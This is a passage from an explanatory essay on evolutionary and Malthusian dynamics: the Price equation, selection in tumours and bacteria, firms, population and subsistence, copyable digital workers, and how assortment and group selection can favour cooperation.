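Selection also changes little if offspring don't resemble their parents. Suppose only one child in ten copies its parent, and each of the others copies a random member of the parents' generation. Cooperators still have the same reduced share of the children, but many defectors' children now cooperate. The last term of the equation cancels nine tenths of the first, so cooperation falls by 0.6 percentage points instead of 5.9.

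Luck can hide a small advantage or wipe it out. Suppose fifty garment makers pay well and each has an 11% yearly risk of bankruptcy, while fifty others pay badly and each has a 10% risk. The group that pays well will have, on average, half a bankruptcy more each year, but chance commonly moves either group's total up or down by two. Similarly, a new mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, as Yudkowsky notes, because the first few carriers may die for unrelated reasons.

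Selection depends on fitness relative to the rest of the population. Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" whose carrier saves the whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common, because those without it benefit equally. For the same reason, a fish farm that runs its filter doesn't gain market share from the cleaner lake.

Some biologists think the Price equation is much less useful than it looks. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it the equivalent of a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts the word "tautology", which he had used himself, but takes it to mean that the equation expresses the same change in another form. Both sides are partly right. The equation can't predict whether low-wage firms will take over, because someone has to measure their survival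 first, but once those records exist, it can separate the effect of bankruptcies from that of pay cuts, as it did for the garment makers.

### Cancer

Cancer meets the conditions for selection without the complications that come with people. Cells occasionally make errors when they copy their DNA, their daughter cells inherit the errors, and some errors make a cell divide more often or ignore the signals that would normally kill it. In healthy adult tissue, cell births and deaths roughly balance. A line of cells with enough extra births to grow by 1% a day would go from one cell to a billion, about a gram of tumour, in less than six years.

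A tumour that becomes resistant to a drug can seem to have adapted, even though no cell had to change. Diaz and colleagues (2012) studied 24 patients with bowel cancer whose tumours at first had no detectable mutation in a gene called *KRAS*. Such mutations protect tumour cells from the drug panitumumab. In nine of the patients, the mutations later appeared in the blood, generally five to six months after treatment began. The researchers calculated that some cells had already carried the mutations before the first dose. The drug killed the other cells, and the descendants of the resistant ones replaced them.

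The cancer example is less gloomy than Alexander's essay suggests. Cancer causes about one death in six worldwide, so most people die of something else, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. Selection among cells is much more common than cancer. Martincorena and colleagues (2015) examined normal eyelid skin and found that between 18% and 32% of the cells carried mutations that had helped their line spread. Nearly all such lines stop growing long before they are dangerous. So a trait can spread locally without taking over the body, and we can't infer how far it will spread just from the fact that selection favors it.

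### Bacteria that cheat

Researchers can mix cooperators and cheaters in a dish to see what happens. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives hunger through cooperation. Tens of thousands of starving cells exchange chemical signals and gather into a mound, where a small minority become tough spores and most of the rest die. Some mutants don't make a necessary signal, so they produce few or no spores on their own. When mixed with normal cells, they use those cells' signals and produce more than their share of the spores.

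Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed each cheating strain with normal cells. According to *MyxoEE-2*, the laboratory's summary of the work, there were three such strains, and each began as 1% of its population. The bacteria then went through five cycles, each with plentiful food followed by five days of starvation.

The cheaters spread, and in some populations they coexisted with cooperators because cheating gave less advantage once cheaters were common, much as fighting does among hawks. Other populations soon had too few cooperators to make the signals, and the number of spores crashed, even though each cheater had done better than its neighbours until then. Sometimes the cheaters then died out while a few cooperators survived, but in the worst cases the whole population went extinct.

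A mutation unexpectedly made one cheater line cooperative again, and the cheaters it came from could no longer exploit it. The new strain, which the researchers named Phoenix, also displaced the original cooperators. The equation with two fixed types can't describe this outcome because it has no way for a third type to appear.

How well cheaters do also depends on conditions before they compete with cooperators. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer found, in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024), that cheaters gained an advantage after the bacteria had grown with plenty of food, but that this advantage generally shrank or vanished if food had been scarce. The experiments are good evidence that selection can destroy the cooperation a population depends on. It is hard to infer from them how often this happens in nature, because the experimenters chose strong cheaters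 and kept the populations well mixed, which makes cooperators easy to exploit.

### Do markets work like evolution?

Alexander thinks people underrate the comparison between capitalism and evolution. In his account, companies that customers like survive, expand and inspire imitators, and the others go bankrupt and "die out along with their company DNA". Bankruptcy does remove some firms, but it is doubtful that firms have anything that works like DNA.

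Alchian thought that imitation serves as heredity among firms. Managers can't be sure why a rival succeeded, so they copy whatever the successful firms have in common. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, a firm's "genes" are its routines, its regular ways of hiring, producing and setting prices. A firm that earns enough keeps its routines, while one that earns too little searches for better ones or copies a competitor's. Routines also spread because profitable firms invest and grow.

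Nelson and Winter's firms therefore change partly by selection and partly by choice. Unlike a cancer cell, a firm in trouble can change its routines before it fails and pass on the new ones. So an industry can reach Alexander's result faster than it would by selection alone. It can also reverse the change faster, because firms can respond to a minimum wage within days.

Yudkowsky doubts that firms copy themselves well enough for evolution to achieve much. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a new company can't copy them. If a company's descendants no longer resemble it after four generations, selection can accumulate over only about that many. DNA copies itself with about one error in a hundred million letters. Yudkowsky compares bankrupt companies to stars that explode early. We see fewer short-lived stars, but long-lived stars don't pass on their longevity to new ones.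 He concludes that people design the complicated features of companies, and bankruptcy only removes some of the designs.

Evidence on imitation gives him some support. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and colleagues gave a random selection of large Indian textile plants free advice on ordinary practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose 17% in the first year. These methods had been standard elsewhere for decades, yet competition had not made the firms adopt them.

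But losing a trait takes much less selection than building a complicated one. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of self-copying machines with an off switch. If one machine's copies lack the switch, a single round of selection is enough for a disaster. Paying low wages doesn't require a complicated design either.

Copying still affects how far the loss goes. Suppose half of all garment makers pay well, and each year 20% of the firms that pay well and 10% of the others go bankrupt. If new firms copy the survivors at random, fewer than 1% of firms pay well after about forty years. If half of all new founders choose to pay well whatever the survivors do, the share settles at one third. Alexander's prediction that the value disappears completely therefore holds only if new firms copy survivors faithfully or owners abandon the value by choice.

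Selection also requires a strong link between the value and survival. Economists used to study this link with revenue figures, which combine a plant's efficiency with its prices. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American plants that made nearly uniform products, such as concrete, sugar and ice, for which they had both prices and physical quantities. Efficient plants tended to charge less. Efficiency helped a plant survive, but demand for its products mattered more.

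So markets select for profit, and low costs are only one source of it. A garment maker who pays well could survive with a good location, loyal customers or workers who rarely quit. These advantages weaken the pressure to cut wages but don't remove it, because a firm that could keep them while paying less would earn still more. Demand can differ between firms even for concrete, which is much the same everywhere, and it can probably differ more for clothing.

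### Mowshowitz on perfect competition

In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy every value that doesn't help anyone compete. But plenty of value remains in the world, so he concludes that competition is imperfect.

Economists call a market perfectly competitive if it has many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information and nothing to stop firms from entering or leaving. The price then falls to the cost of making one more unit, and an owner who spends money on anything that doesn't raise output or cut costs makes a loss. Real markets rarely come close to this. Under perfect competition, plants that were much less productive than their rivals would have closed, but according to Chad Syverson, a plant near the top in productivity in a typical American manufacturing industry makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near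 the bottom.

Even a perfect market for shirts would not destroy all value, because customers would get cheap shirts. Mowshowitz says the worst case is a world where every consumer is also a producer under this pressure and has nothing left to spend. He also thinks extreme competition undermines itself, because people under enough pressure stop raising children, repairing things and saving for emergencies, and then a shock destroys the system and a looser one replaces it. The bacteria show how this can happen. Even if such a collapse limits how bad things can get, the people who live through it still suffer.

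There are two ways to resist Wilberg's conclusion. First, selection may not have finished. In the version of the game with a base of 100 offspring, most of the population still cooperates after a hundred generations, although cooperation is disappearing. Second, as he suggests in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, today's cooperation may depend on a temporary surplus, perhaps from fossil fuels. He concedes that cooperation sometimes increases, which it never does in his model.

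The history of art is a problem for both replies. People were painting caves in Indonesia at least 51,000 years ago, or about 2,000 generations, and for nearly all that time nobody had fossil fuels. If making art had reduced people's offspring by even 1%, and children had always made art only if their parents did, a population that began with equal numbers of artists and non-artists would now have about one artist in 500 million. Either art had benefits that made up for any lost offspring, perhaps by attracting mates or holding groups together, or people kept taking it up whatever their parents did.

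Neither explanation guarantees that art will last. If art survived because it was useful, it could lose that protection when something else did the same job with fewer resources. Similarly, in Alexander's coffee example, drinkers lose their protection when growers can profit from a pesticide that harms them. Mowshowitz concedes that the pessimists may be right about the very long run, in a technologically advanced world where little changes and shocks no longer break up the worst systems.

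## Malthusian dynamics: how growing numbers use up a surplus

The replicator equation describes the shares of different types in a population, while Malthusian dynamics concern its total size. The English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that people with plenty of food multiply until the plenty is gone.

### A valley with a better plough

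In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark derives this result from three assumptions: birth rates rise with income, death rates fall with income, and income per head falls as the population grows. The last assumption holds because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.

Suppose a valley has *X* fields and *L* people, and income per head is

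*y* = *A* · √(*X* / *L*),

where *A* measures technology. With 100 fields, 100 people and *A* at 10, everyone has 10 sacks of grain a year. Suppose also that each year there are 20 + *y* births and 40 − *y* deaths per thousand people. At 10 sacks both numbers are 30, so the population stays constant. That income is the subsistence level, *y*∗.

A better plough now doubles *A* to 20. Income jumps to 20 sacks, and the population starts growing by 2% a year. Growth slows as the land fills up, and it stops at 400 people with 10 sacks each. In general, the population settles at

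*L* = *X* · (*A* / *y*∗)².

Doubling *A* therefore ends in four times as many people at the old income.

Only the birth and death rates affect income in the long run. If couples married younger and had four more births per thousand people at every income, *y*∗ would fall to 8 sacks. With the old plough, the valley would then hold 156 people, and their life expectancy would be 31 years instead of 33. Clean drinking water that prevented four deaths per thousand would also lower income to 8 sacks, although people would live to 36 on average. War and disease raise the death rate and so leave the survivors richer.

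Subsistence income is the income at which population is stable, and it can be fairly comfortable. England's population was stable around both 1400 and 1650, so incomes were at subsistence both times. According to Clark, a farm labourer's daily wage was worth about 18 pounds of wheat in 1400 and 9 pounds in 1650, and two pounds a day are enough to live and work on. Late marriage helped keep incomes up. *The Malthusian Trap*, a short introduction to the subject, describes a European pattern in which women first married at an average age of 24 to 26 and 10% to 25% never married. Around 1650 the average woman had only 3.6 children.

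### Where an externality comes in

The model doesn't require the people in the valley to have rivals, differ from one another, or have children who resemble them. It doesn't require them to make choices either, so it also applies to animals. Clark mentions a forty-year study of wildebeest in which undernutrition caused 75% of deaths.

But an extra person can leave the neighbours with less. If the 100 people share everything equally, one more adds about 5 sacks to the harvest and takes 10, so the others lose 5 sacks between them. The parents bear very little of this loss, just as a farmer on the lake bears little of the damage from his own waste, so they may have more children.

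This externality depends on who owns the land. If workers earn only what they add to the harvest, a newcomer takes no more than he produces. Other workers' wages fall, but landowners gain what those workers lose. If each family divides its own land among its children, the loss stays within the family. Even then, the population can grow until everyone is at subsistence, because parents may prefer four poor children to two comfortable ones. Crowding therefore doesn't require an externality, though one can make it worse.

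### When family size is inherited

Suppose a few families in the valley have four more births per thousand people a year than the others at every income, and their children keep up the custom. At 10 sacks these families grow by 0.4% a year while the others only replace themselves. As the population grows, income falls below 10 sacks and the others decline. Eventually only the large families are left. Selection has lowered *y*∗ from 10 sacks each to 8, which the plough could not do.

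The process is slow. If the large families start as 1% of the valley, they take about 1,150 years to become half of it. If most children copied the neighbours instead of their parents, it would take much longer.

### Agriculture

Alexander calls the spread of farming a "classic Malthusian trap", but he explains it by competition between peoples, which is selection among groups. The Malthusian part comes earlier, when farming makes the farmers' population grow.

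Suppose foraging supports 100 people in the valley and farming raises *A* from 10 to 40. The first farmers are four times as rich as their parents. After some centuries there are 1,600 of them, and they are no richer than the foragers were. By then they can't go back to foraging, because it would give 1,600 people only 2.5 sacks each and most would die. Farming can therefore be hard to reverse even for a people with no neighbours. If they have neighbours who forage, the farmers outnumber them sixteen to one.

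The simple model doesn't explain why farmers were *worse* off. In skeletons studied by the anthropologist Lawrence Angel, men's average height fell from 177 to 165 centimetres after farming arrived. Ross Sackett estimated in 1996 that foragers worked under six hours a day and intensive farmers about nine. One possible reason is that *y*∗ fell, because a settled mother doesn't have to carry a small child from camp to camp and so can have the next one sooner.

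### Incomes before 1800

If the model is right, countries with better technology should once have had more people but not richer ones. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this on 31 countries in the year 1500, using the time since a country took up farming as a stand-in for its level of technology. A country with 1% more years of farming had 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per head, which was not distinguishable from zero. Countries with more productive land also had denser populations but hardly any extra income.

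The weak point is the income figures, which the economist Angus Maddison estimated partly by guesswork. If he expected poor countries to have stayed poor, the result could reflect that expectation. Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with better records and still found no clear effect on income in 1500.

England has much better records. Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues halved its population, and wages rose steeply. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Clark and McComb (2021) report in *Before the Dawn* that real day wages were above their 1800 level in about half of the decades between the 1200s and 1800.

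Other historians disagree. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that English output per person grew by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1801, enough to nearly triple it over the period. Both findings could be true if people came to work many more days a year. By one estimate, the working year rose from about 100 days in 1360 to almost 350 in 1850.

Clark and McComb test the idea of a 100-day working year with the wages of workers whose employers sometimes fed them. A man who worked 100 days a year had to live for 3.65 days on each day's pay, so a day's food could cost at most 27% of that pay. The actual share was about 41% between 1350 and 1602, and almost the same in 1834. This is hard to reconcile with a 100-day year, though the sample is small, with only eight observations from 1350 to 1399.

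Even if English wages had no trend, they could stay high for a long time. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that doubling real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population would have taken 116 years to recover half its losses on one version of their estimates and 354 years on another.

With such a weak response, steady progress can keep people well above subsistence. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade until 1800. In the valley's formula, the population has to grow by 4% a decade to cancel out a 2% improvement in technology, and it grows that fast only if people are well off. Under the two estimates of the response, income would settle at about 1.6 or 2.5 times *y*∗ and stay there as long as the improvements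 continued.

### Is the long run too long?

The historian Bret Devereaux makes a similar point about time in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). He accepts that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises if you wait long enough. But farming societies are only some thousands of years old, and new crops, trade, mills and draught animals kept creating what he calls "headroom". A plague, an invasion or another invention usually arrived before the population had used up that headroom. For anyone comparing the Roman Empire with Sparta, the centuries before equilibrium matter more than the equilibrium itself.

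The slow English response supports him. His observation that world population never stopped growing is weaker evidence, because population also grows in the model when technology improves. Growth was also extremely slow. Clark calculates that before 1800 the average woman had 2.005 children who survived to adulthood.

Devereaux also objects that many comforts have little to do with survival. Two peasants may each eat 3,000 calories a day, but one has a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while the other has a thatched hut and a well.

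### Bread and flowers

Dutta, Levine and colleagues turn this objection into a model in *Entertaining Malthus* (2018). In the model, people need food to survive but also enjoy goods that don't affect population growth. Lemin Wu, a co-author, calls the two kinds of goods bread and flowers in his own version, *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015).

Suppose people divide their work equally between making bread and growing flowers, and the population is constant when each person has two loaves a day. At first each person also has two flowers. If someone finds a way to grow twice as many flowers, everyone permanently has four, because flowers don't feed children and so the population doesn't grow. If someone instead finds a way to make twice as much bread, the population grows until each person is back to two loaves, but now has only one flower. Wu thinks farming made people poorer in this way.

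His modern examples include tea, coffee and sugar, which historians have estimated were worth at least 16% of income to the English by the late 1700s. Potatoes, by contrast, account for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since sugar contains calories and people boil the water for tea, but the difference is large.

In Wu's model, people may keep a luxury because it attracts mates. Anyone who gives it up has more to eat but a worse chance of marrying. The population is smaller than it would be without the luxury, but those who are born enjoy it. Art might be such a luxury, and so could have lasted even among hungry people. In Alexander's example, however, rats that make art leave fewer young.

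But if luxuries can raise living standards without limit, a Malthusian explanation of poverty is incomplete. Living standards rise in Wu's model whenever flower production improves faster than bread production, so he has to explain why they didn't rise for thousands of years. He attributes this to migration and conquest. People tended to move from places with plenty of food and few luxuries to places with more luxuries, and they took their farming methods with them. In his simulations, even a slight bias in this direction cancels a strong tendency to grow richer. The historical stagnation would then come partly from competition between groups, as Alexander thought about farming.

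### When richer people have fewer children

The assumption that births rise with income stopped being true in many countries in the late nineteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that parents began to spend more on educating each child and that women gained more say within marriage. In the early 1960s women worldwide had about five children on average, and they now have a little over two.

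This reverses the mechanism in the valley. If high incomes lead to fewer births than deaths, the population shrinks, each person has more land, and incomes do not fall back.

Inherited family size could eventually bring the old pattern back. The Amish of North America number about 400,000 and have doubled roughly every twenty years. At that rate, they would outnumber today's world population in less than 300 years. This is not a forecast, because they would need to find enough farmland and keep nearly all their children in the faith. But it shows that birth rates won't necessarily stay low forever just because the world average is low today.

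### Whalefall and the dream time

Alexander calls the present an "age of whalefall", after the dead whales that feed animals on the sea floor. He takes the idea partly from the economist Robin Hanson, who called our era the "dream time" in a 2009 blog post. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live near subsistence again, and to look back on us as rich enough to indulge strange beliefs and habits.

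A whale carcass is a misleading picture of modern wealth. Animals that find a carcass breed until its fixed supply of food is gone. Fossil fuels are also a fixed supply, but much of the rise in incomes came from better methods, which people don't use up, and people who became rich had fewer children.

Hanson's claim that growth must slow down is much stronger. If output grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, which is far more than the number of atoms in our galaxy. But slower growth doesn't make anyone poor. If the population stayed constant when growth stopped, incomes would stay at the level they had reached. They would fall back to subsistence only if the population also started growing again.

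### Minds that can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson had already described a way for a population to grow very fast, and he later expanded the paper into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines computer simulations of particular human brains that can work as well as the people they came from. Anyone with the hardware can make another worker by copying an existing one. Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument about digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014).

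Suppose a copy can earn $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour in hardware and electricity. Making more copies is profitable until the wage falls to $1. If wages fall with numbers as income does in the valley, the number of workers must grow a hundredfold before that happens. A human population growing by 1% a year would take over 450 years to grow that much. If the number of copies doubled every month, it would take less than seven months.

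Total output would meanwhile rise tenfold, and so would landowners' income. Hanson expects humans who own property to do well. A person who owns nothing and competes with the copies for work would earn $1 an hour, which may not pay for food.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Copies can do nearly all paid work. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), find that wages collapse if machines can do every task, but can keep rising if there is an endless supply of harder tasks that only people can do.
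- Copies are cheap to run. In a 2025 paper, *We Won't Be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo concludes that wages would approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a carpenter's work took $40 of computing an hour, carpenters could still earn about $40.
- Nobody can enforce a limit on copying. Most minds might refuse to be copied, but one willing mind could supply all the workers.
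- Workers multiply faster than the other things they need. Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI argued in 2025 that wages could fall below human subsistence if AI workers outpaced the growth of machines, land and other resources. Better technology pushes wages the other way, so the result depends on which grows faster.

Alexander expects those who copy themselves to outcompete those who don't, which would be selection. Hanson's result doesn't require selection, because wages would fall to the cost of hardware even if every copy were identical, as long as someone profited from making the next one. AI companies already run many copies of one model and decide how many to run, whether or not the model tends to copy itself.

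It also matters whether the copies have experiences. Hanson's simulated people do, and he thinks their lives could be worth living even at subsistence. If AI workers feel nothing, low wages can be a hardship only for the humans who have to compete with them.

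## When selection favours cooperation: assortment and competition between groups

In the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, cooperators die out because a defector is as likely as a cooperator to meet someone who cooperates. Selection can favour cooperators if they mostly meet each other, or if groups with many cooperators outgrow groups with few.

### Hamilton's rule

Suppose an individual's partner is of its own type with probability *r*, and is otherwise a random member of the population. The number *r* measures *assortment*. If *p* is the cooperators' share of the population, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a defector's partner cooperates with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. The difference is always *r*. So if cooperating costs *c* offspring and gives the partner *b*, cooperators leave more offspring than defectors when

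*rb* > *c*.

For example, suppose *b* is 3, *c* is 1, *r* is 0.5 and only 10% of the population cooperates. A cooperator then has a 55% chance of a cooperating partner and gains 0.65 offspring on average. A defector has a 5% chance and gains 0.15.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published this rule in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. *r* is 1/2 between full siblings and 1/8 between first cousins. The simple form holds only if cooperating reduces an individual's offspring by the same number whether its partner cooperates or defects. With the payoffs used earlier for selection (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating means 2 fewer offspring if the partner cooperates and 1 fewer if the partner defects. Rare cooperators then spread if *r* is above 1/3, but they take over completely only if it is above 1/2. If *r* is 0.4, cooperators settle at a third of the population.

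Assortment can arise without kinship. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, argue that whether a helping gene spreads depends on how much help its carriers receive, whoever it comes from. In theory, even help that kills the helper can evolve among individuals who are not genetically similar.

Their version of the rule covers groups as well as pairs. For example, there could be many lakes like Alexander's, each with a thousand fish farms, where new farms copy successful ones. A filter costs $300 and brings $1 to every farm on its lake. Filtering spreads if farms with filters have, on average, over 299 more filtering neighbours than farms without. In Hamilton's terms, *b* is $1,000 and *c* is $300, so *r* must be above 0.3.

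### Neighbours on a network

Cooperators can also end up together because offspring stay near their parents. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, gave each individual *k* neighbours. A cooperator pays *c* for each neighbour, and each neighbour gets *b*. From time to time a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, with better odds for those with higher payoffs. Selection favours cooperation if

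*b*/*c* > *k*.

This is because a cooperator competing for the gap has, on average, one more cooperator among its other neighbours than a competing defector. Its extra benefit is *b* and its total cost is *ck*. With four neighbours, the benefit must therefore be more than four times the cost, and 1/*k* takes the place of *r* in the condition.

The result assumes a large population in which the game has only a small effect on fitness. It also depends on how individuals replace each other. If they imitate successful neighbours instead of dying and being replaced, the benefit must be more than *k* + 2 times the cost. If a successful individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because a cooperator at the edge of a cluster competes directly with the defector it is helping. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities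 for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that selection does not favour cooperation under this last rule for any starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 Spanish students play a prisoner's dilemma on two large networks, one of them with a few highly connected players, and neither network promoted cooperation. Rand and colleagues (2014) varied *b*/*c* and *k* separately. Cooperation stayed high when *b*/*c* was greater than *k*, and decayed when it wasn't or when the experimenters kept reshuffling the players. The rule therefore seems to work for people in small, stable neighbourhoods, but for someone with hundreds of neighbours it requires a benefit hundreds of times the cost.

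### Losing in every group and winning overall

The share of cooperators can fall in every group and still rise in the population as a whole. For example, suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Each member's number of offspring is 1 plus the share of cooperators in the group, minus 0.1 if the member cooperates.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
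|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.58 |
| Offspring per defector | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 136 of 172 | 22 of 118 | 158 of 290 |
| Their new share | 79.1% | 18.6% | 54.5% |

Defectors do better than cooperators in both groups, but most cooperators live in the group that grows faster, so their overall share rises from 50% to 54.5%.

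The Price equation can separate the two effects. As Frank explains, it can be applied to its own last term. If the parties in the equation are groups, then the change inside each group is itself the result of selection among its members. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, this gives

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*₉, *z*₉) + E[Cov₉(*w*, *z*)],

where the subscript 9 simply labels a group. The first covariance is between the groups' average fitness and their share of cooperators, with larger groups counting for more. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* uses it as the formal definition of group selection. The last term is the average covariance inside the groups. Here the first is 0.081 and the second −0.016, for a total of 0.065. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.45 gives the rise of about 4.5 percentage points.

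Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Each cooperator adds 0.01 to the fitness of all 100 members of its group, so *b* is 1, and *c* is 0.1. In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), *r* is the fraction of the variance that lies between groups, which here is 0.09 out of 0.25, or 0.36, so *rb* − *c* is 0.26. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* rearranges this difference into a part between groups, (*b* − *c*)*r*, and a part within them, −*c*(1 − *r*). These are 0.324 and −0.064, which add up to 0.26. Multiplying 0.26 by the variance of 0.25 gives the same 0.065.

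The gain lasts only if something keeps producing groups that differ. If the two groups stay apart, cooperators reach about 69% of the total after seven or eight generations, when nearly everyone belongs to the first group, and then decline as defectors spread inside it. Reshuffling everyone at random into groups of 100 would make cooperation start falling immediately, because the groups would hardly differ and *r* would be only about 0.01.

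### Groups that split

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006) built a model in which splitting does this. Individuals reproduce one at a time, those with higher payoffs more often, and their offspring join the same group. When a group reaches its maximum size *n*, it occasionally splits in two and a random group dies out. Otherwise one of its own members dies. Defectors multiply faster than cooperators within a group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster. With *m* groups, selection favours cooperation if

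*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*.

With 50 groups of up to 10 members, the benefit of cooperation needs to be only 1.2 times the cost for selection to favour it. With 10 groups of up to 50, the benefit must be six times the cost.

The formula assumes weak selection, many large groups, and splits so rare that each group comes to contain only one type before the next split. Migration makes cooperation harder. If offspring move to another group as often as full groups split, the required ratio rises by 1. The formula also assumes that every group competes equally with every other, an assumption that *The cancellation effect at the group level* finds throughout the existing models. Real groups often compete mainly with their neighbours. If cooperative groups are next to each other, each has stronger rivals and gains less from cooperating.

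Traulsen and Nowak presented this as a different process from selection among relatives. In *Group selection and kin selection*, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived the same condition from Hamilton's theory, since members of a group that rarely takes in migrants are relatives. They also showed that the model favours cooperation so strongly because its groups compete as wholes. Relatives who stay near each other often compete with one another for food or space instead, which can cancel the whole benefit of helping.

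The dispute over group selection goes back to the 1960s, when V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their breeding for the good of the group and George Williams replied that selection among individuals could explain the same behaviour more simply. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* points out that the older argument for group selection ignored defectors inside the group. *Price's equation made clear* treats kin selection and group selection as two views of one process and the long debate as "largely over nothing". *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* disagrees about networks, because clusters of neighbours don't compete with each other as groups do.

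Most biologists who write about whether the two approaches are equivalent take a middle position. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies, 68 of which discussed the question. Of these, 53 accepted equivalence with qualifications or only in some cases, 12 accepted it outright, and 3 rejected it. For predicting whether cooperation will survive, the choice of approach matters less than whether cooperators get enough extra help to make up for what they lose by cooperating.

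### Hens and viruses

Hens in crowded cages peck each other, sometimes to death, so a breeder who picks the best layers may be picking the most aggressive birds. William Muir (1996) instead kept each cock's daughters together in a cage and selected or rejected the whole cage. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. By then, mortality among the selected hens in group cages was about the same as among unselected hens living alone (9.1%).

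The comparison hens lived in different cages, so part of the improvement could have come from better conditions. But in later tests in shared cages, Muir's hens also survived better than other strains. Because the cage-mates were sisters or half-sisters, the result fits both Hamilton's rule and group selection. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* applies the lesson to team sports and professional organizations, where members who succeed or fail together have less reason to compete with each other.

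In an experiment by Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2006), restraint evolved without the researchers choosing any winners. They grew bacteria in plates of 96 small wells, infected them with a virus, and used a robot to carry samples between wells. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when they shared a well, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had a well to themselves. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was only between neighbouring wells, while rapacious ones evolved when viruses could move anywhere on the network.

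The virus experiment has the same structure as Alexander's foxes and rabbits. A strain that kills its hosts quickly soon runs out of them, and when migration is local, it can reach few new ones. When migrants can go anywhere, the strain always has fresh hosts to infect.

### War and culture in human evolution

The economist Samuel Bowles (2009) asked whether wars between hunter-gatherers could have made people more altruistic. A trait that reduces its carriers' offspring by 3% in each generation would, without any offsetting benefit, fall from 90% of a population to 10% in about 150 generations. Bowles combined archaeological and ethnographic records in which war caused about 14% of adult deaths on average. He calculated that if groups with more altruists won more often, wars on this scale could have allowed altruism to spread even when it considerably reduced the number of offspring altruists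 had.

The records are open to dispute. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that most came from personal quarrels, family disputes and the like. If war was rarer than Bowles thought, it would have exerted weaker selection for altruism.

The biologists Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner object on different grounds, arguing that models of this sort are kin selection under another name, and that the phrase "group selection" encourages people to expect traits that serve the group as a whole. Behaviour that researchers call altruistic may also benefit the individual in the long run. Bowles's case doesn't depend on what the models are called, because he still has to show that war was frequent enough and that groups differed enough. The possibility of long-run benefit is more damaging, since war isn't needed to explain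 a trait that benefits the individual overall.

Cultural differences between groups are much larger than genetic ones. Adrian Bell and colleagues (2009) compared neighbouring countries and found that about 8% of the variation in answers to a survey of values lay between them, against about 0.5% of genetic variation. If these figures stand in for *r*, a helpful custom would need a benefit about 12 times its cost to spread, and a helpful gene 200 times. People who move to a new country often adopt its customs, which helps keep the cultural differences large.

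Even so, the process is slow. Joseph Soltis and colleagues (1995) found that between 2% and 31% of groups in parts of New Guinea died out per generation. They estimated that at such rates a single helpful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Competition among groups could therefore explain old institutions, but not a change of attitudes within one lifetime.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected the whole approach in his 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*. He argued that successful societies expand or last a long time but don't produce many daughter societies that inherit their traits. He also objected that people design customs, whereas mutations are random. Soldiers, he added, often fight because someone forces, pays or deceives them, which requires no evolved taste for sacrifice.

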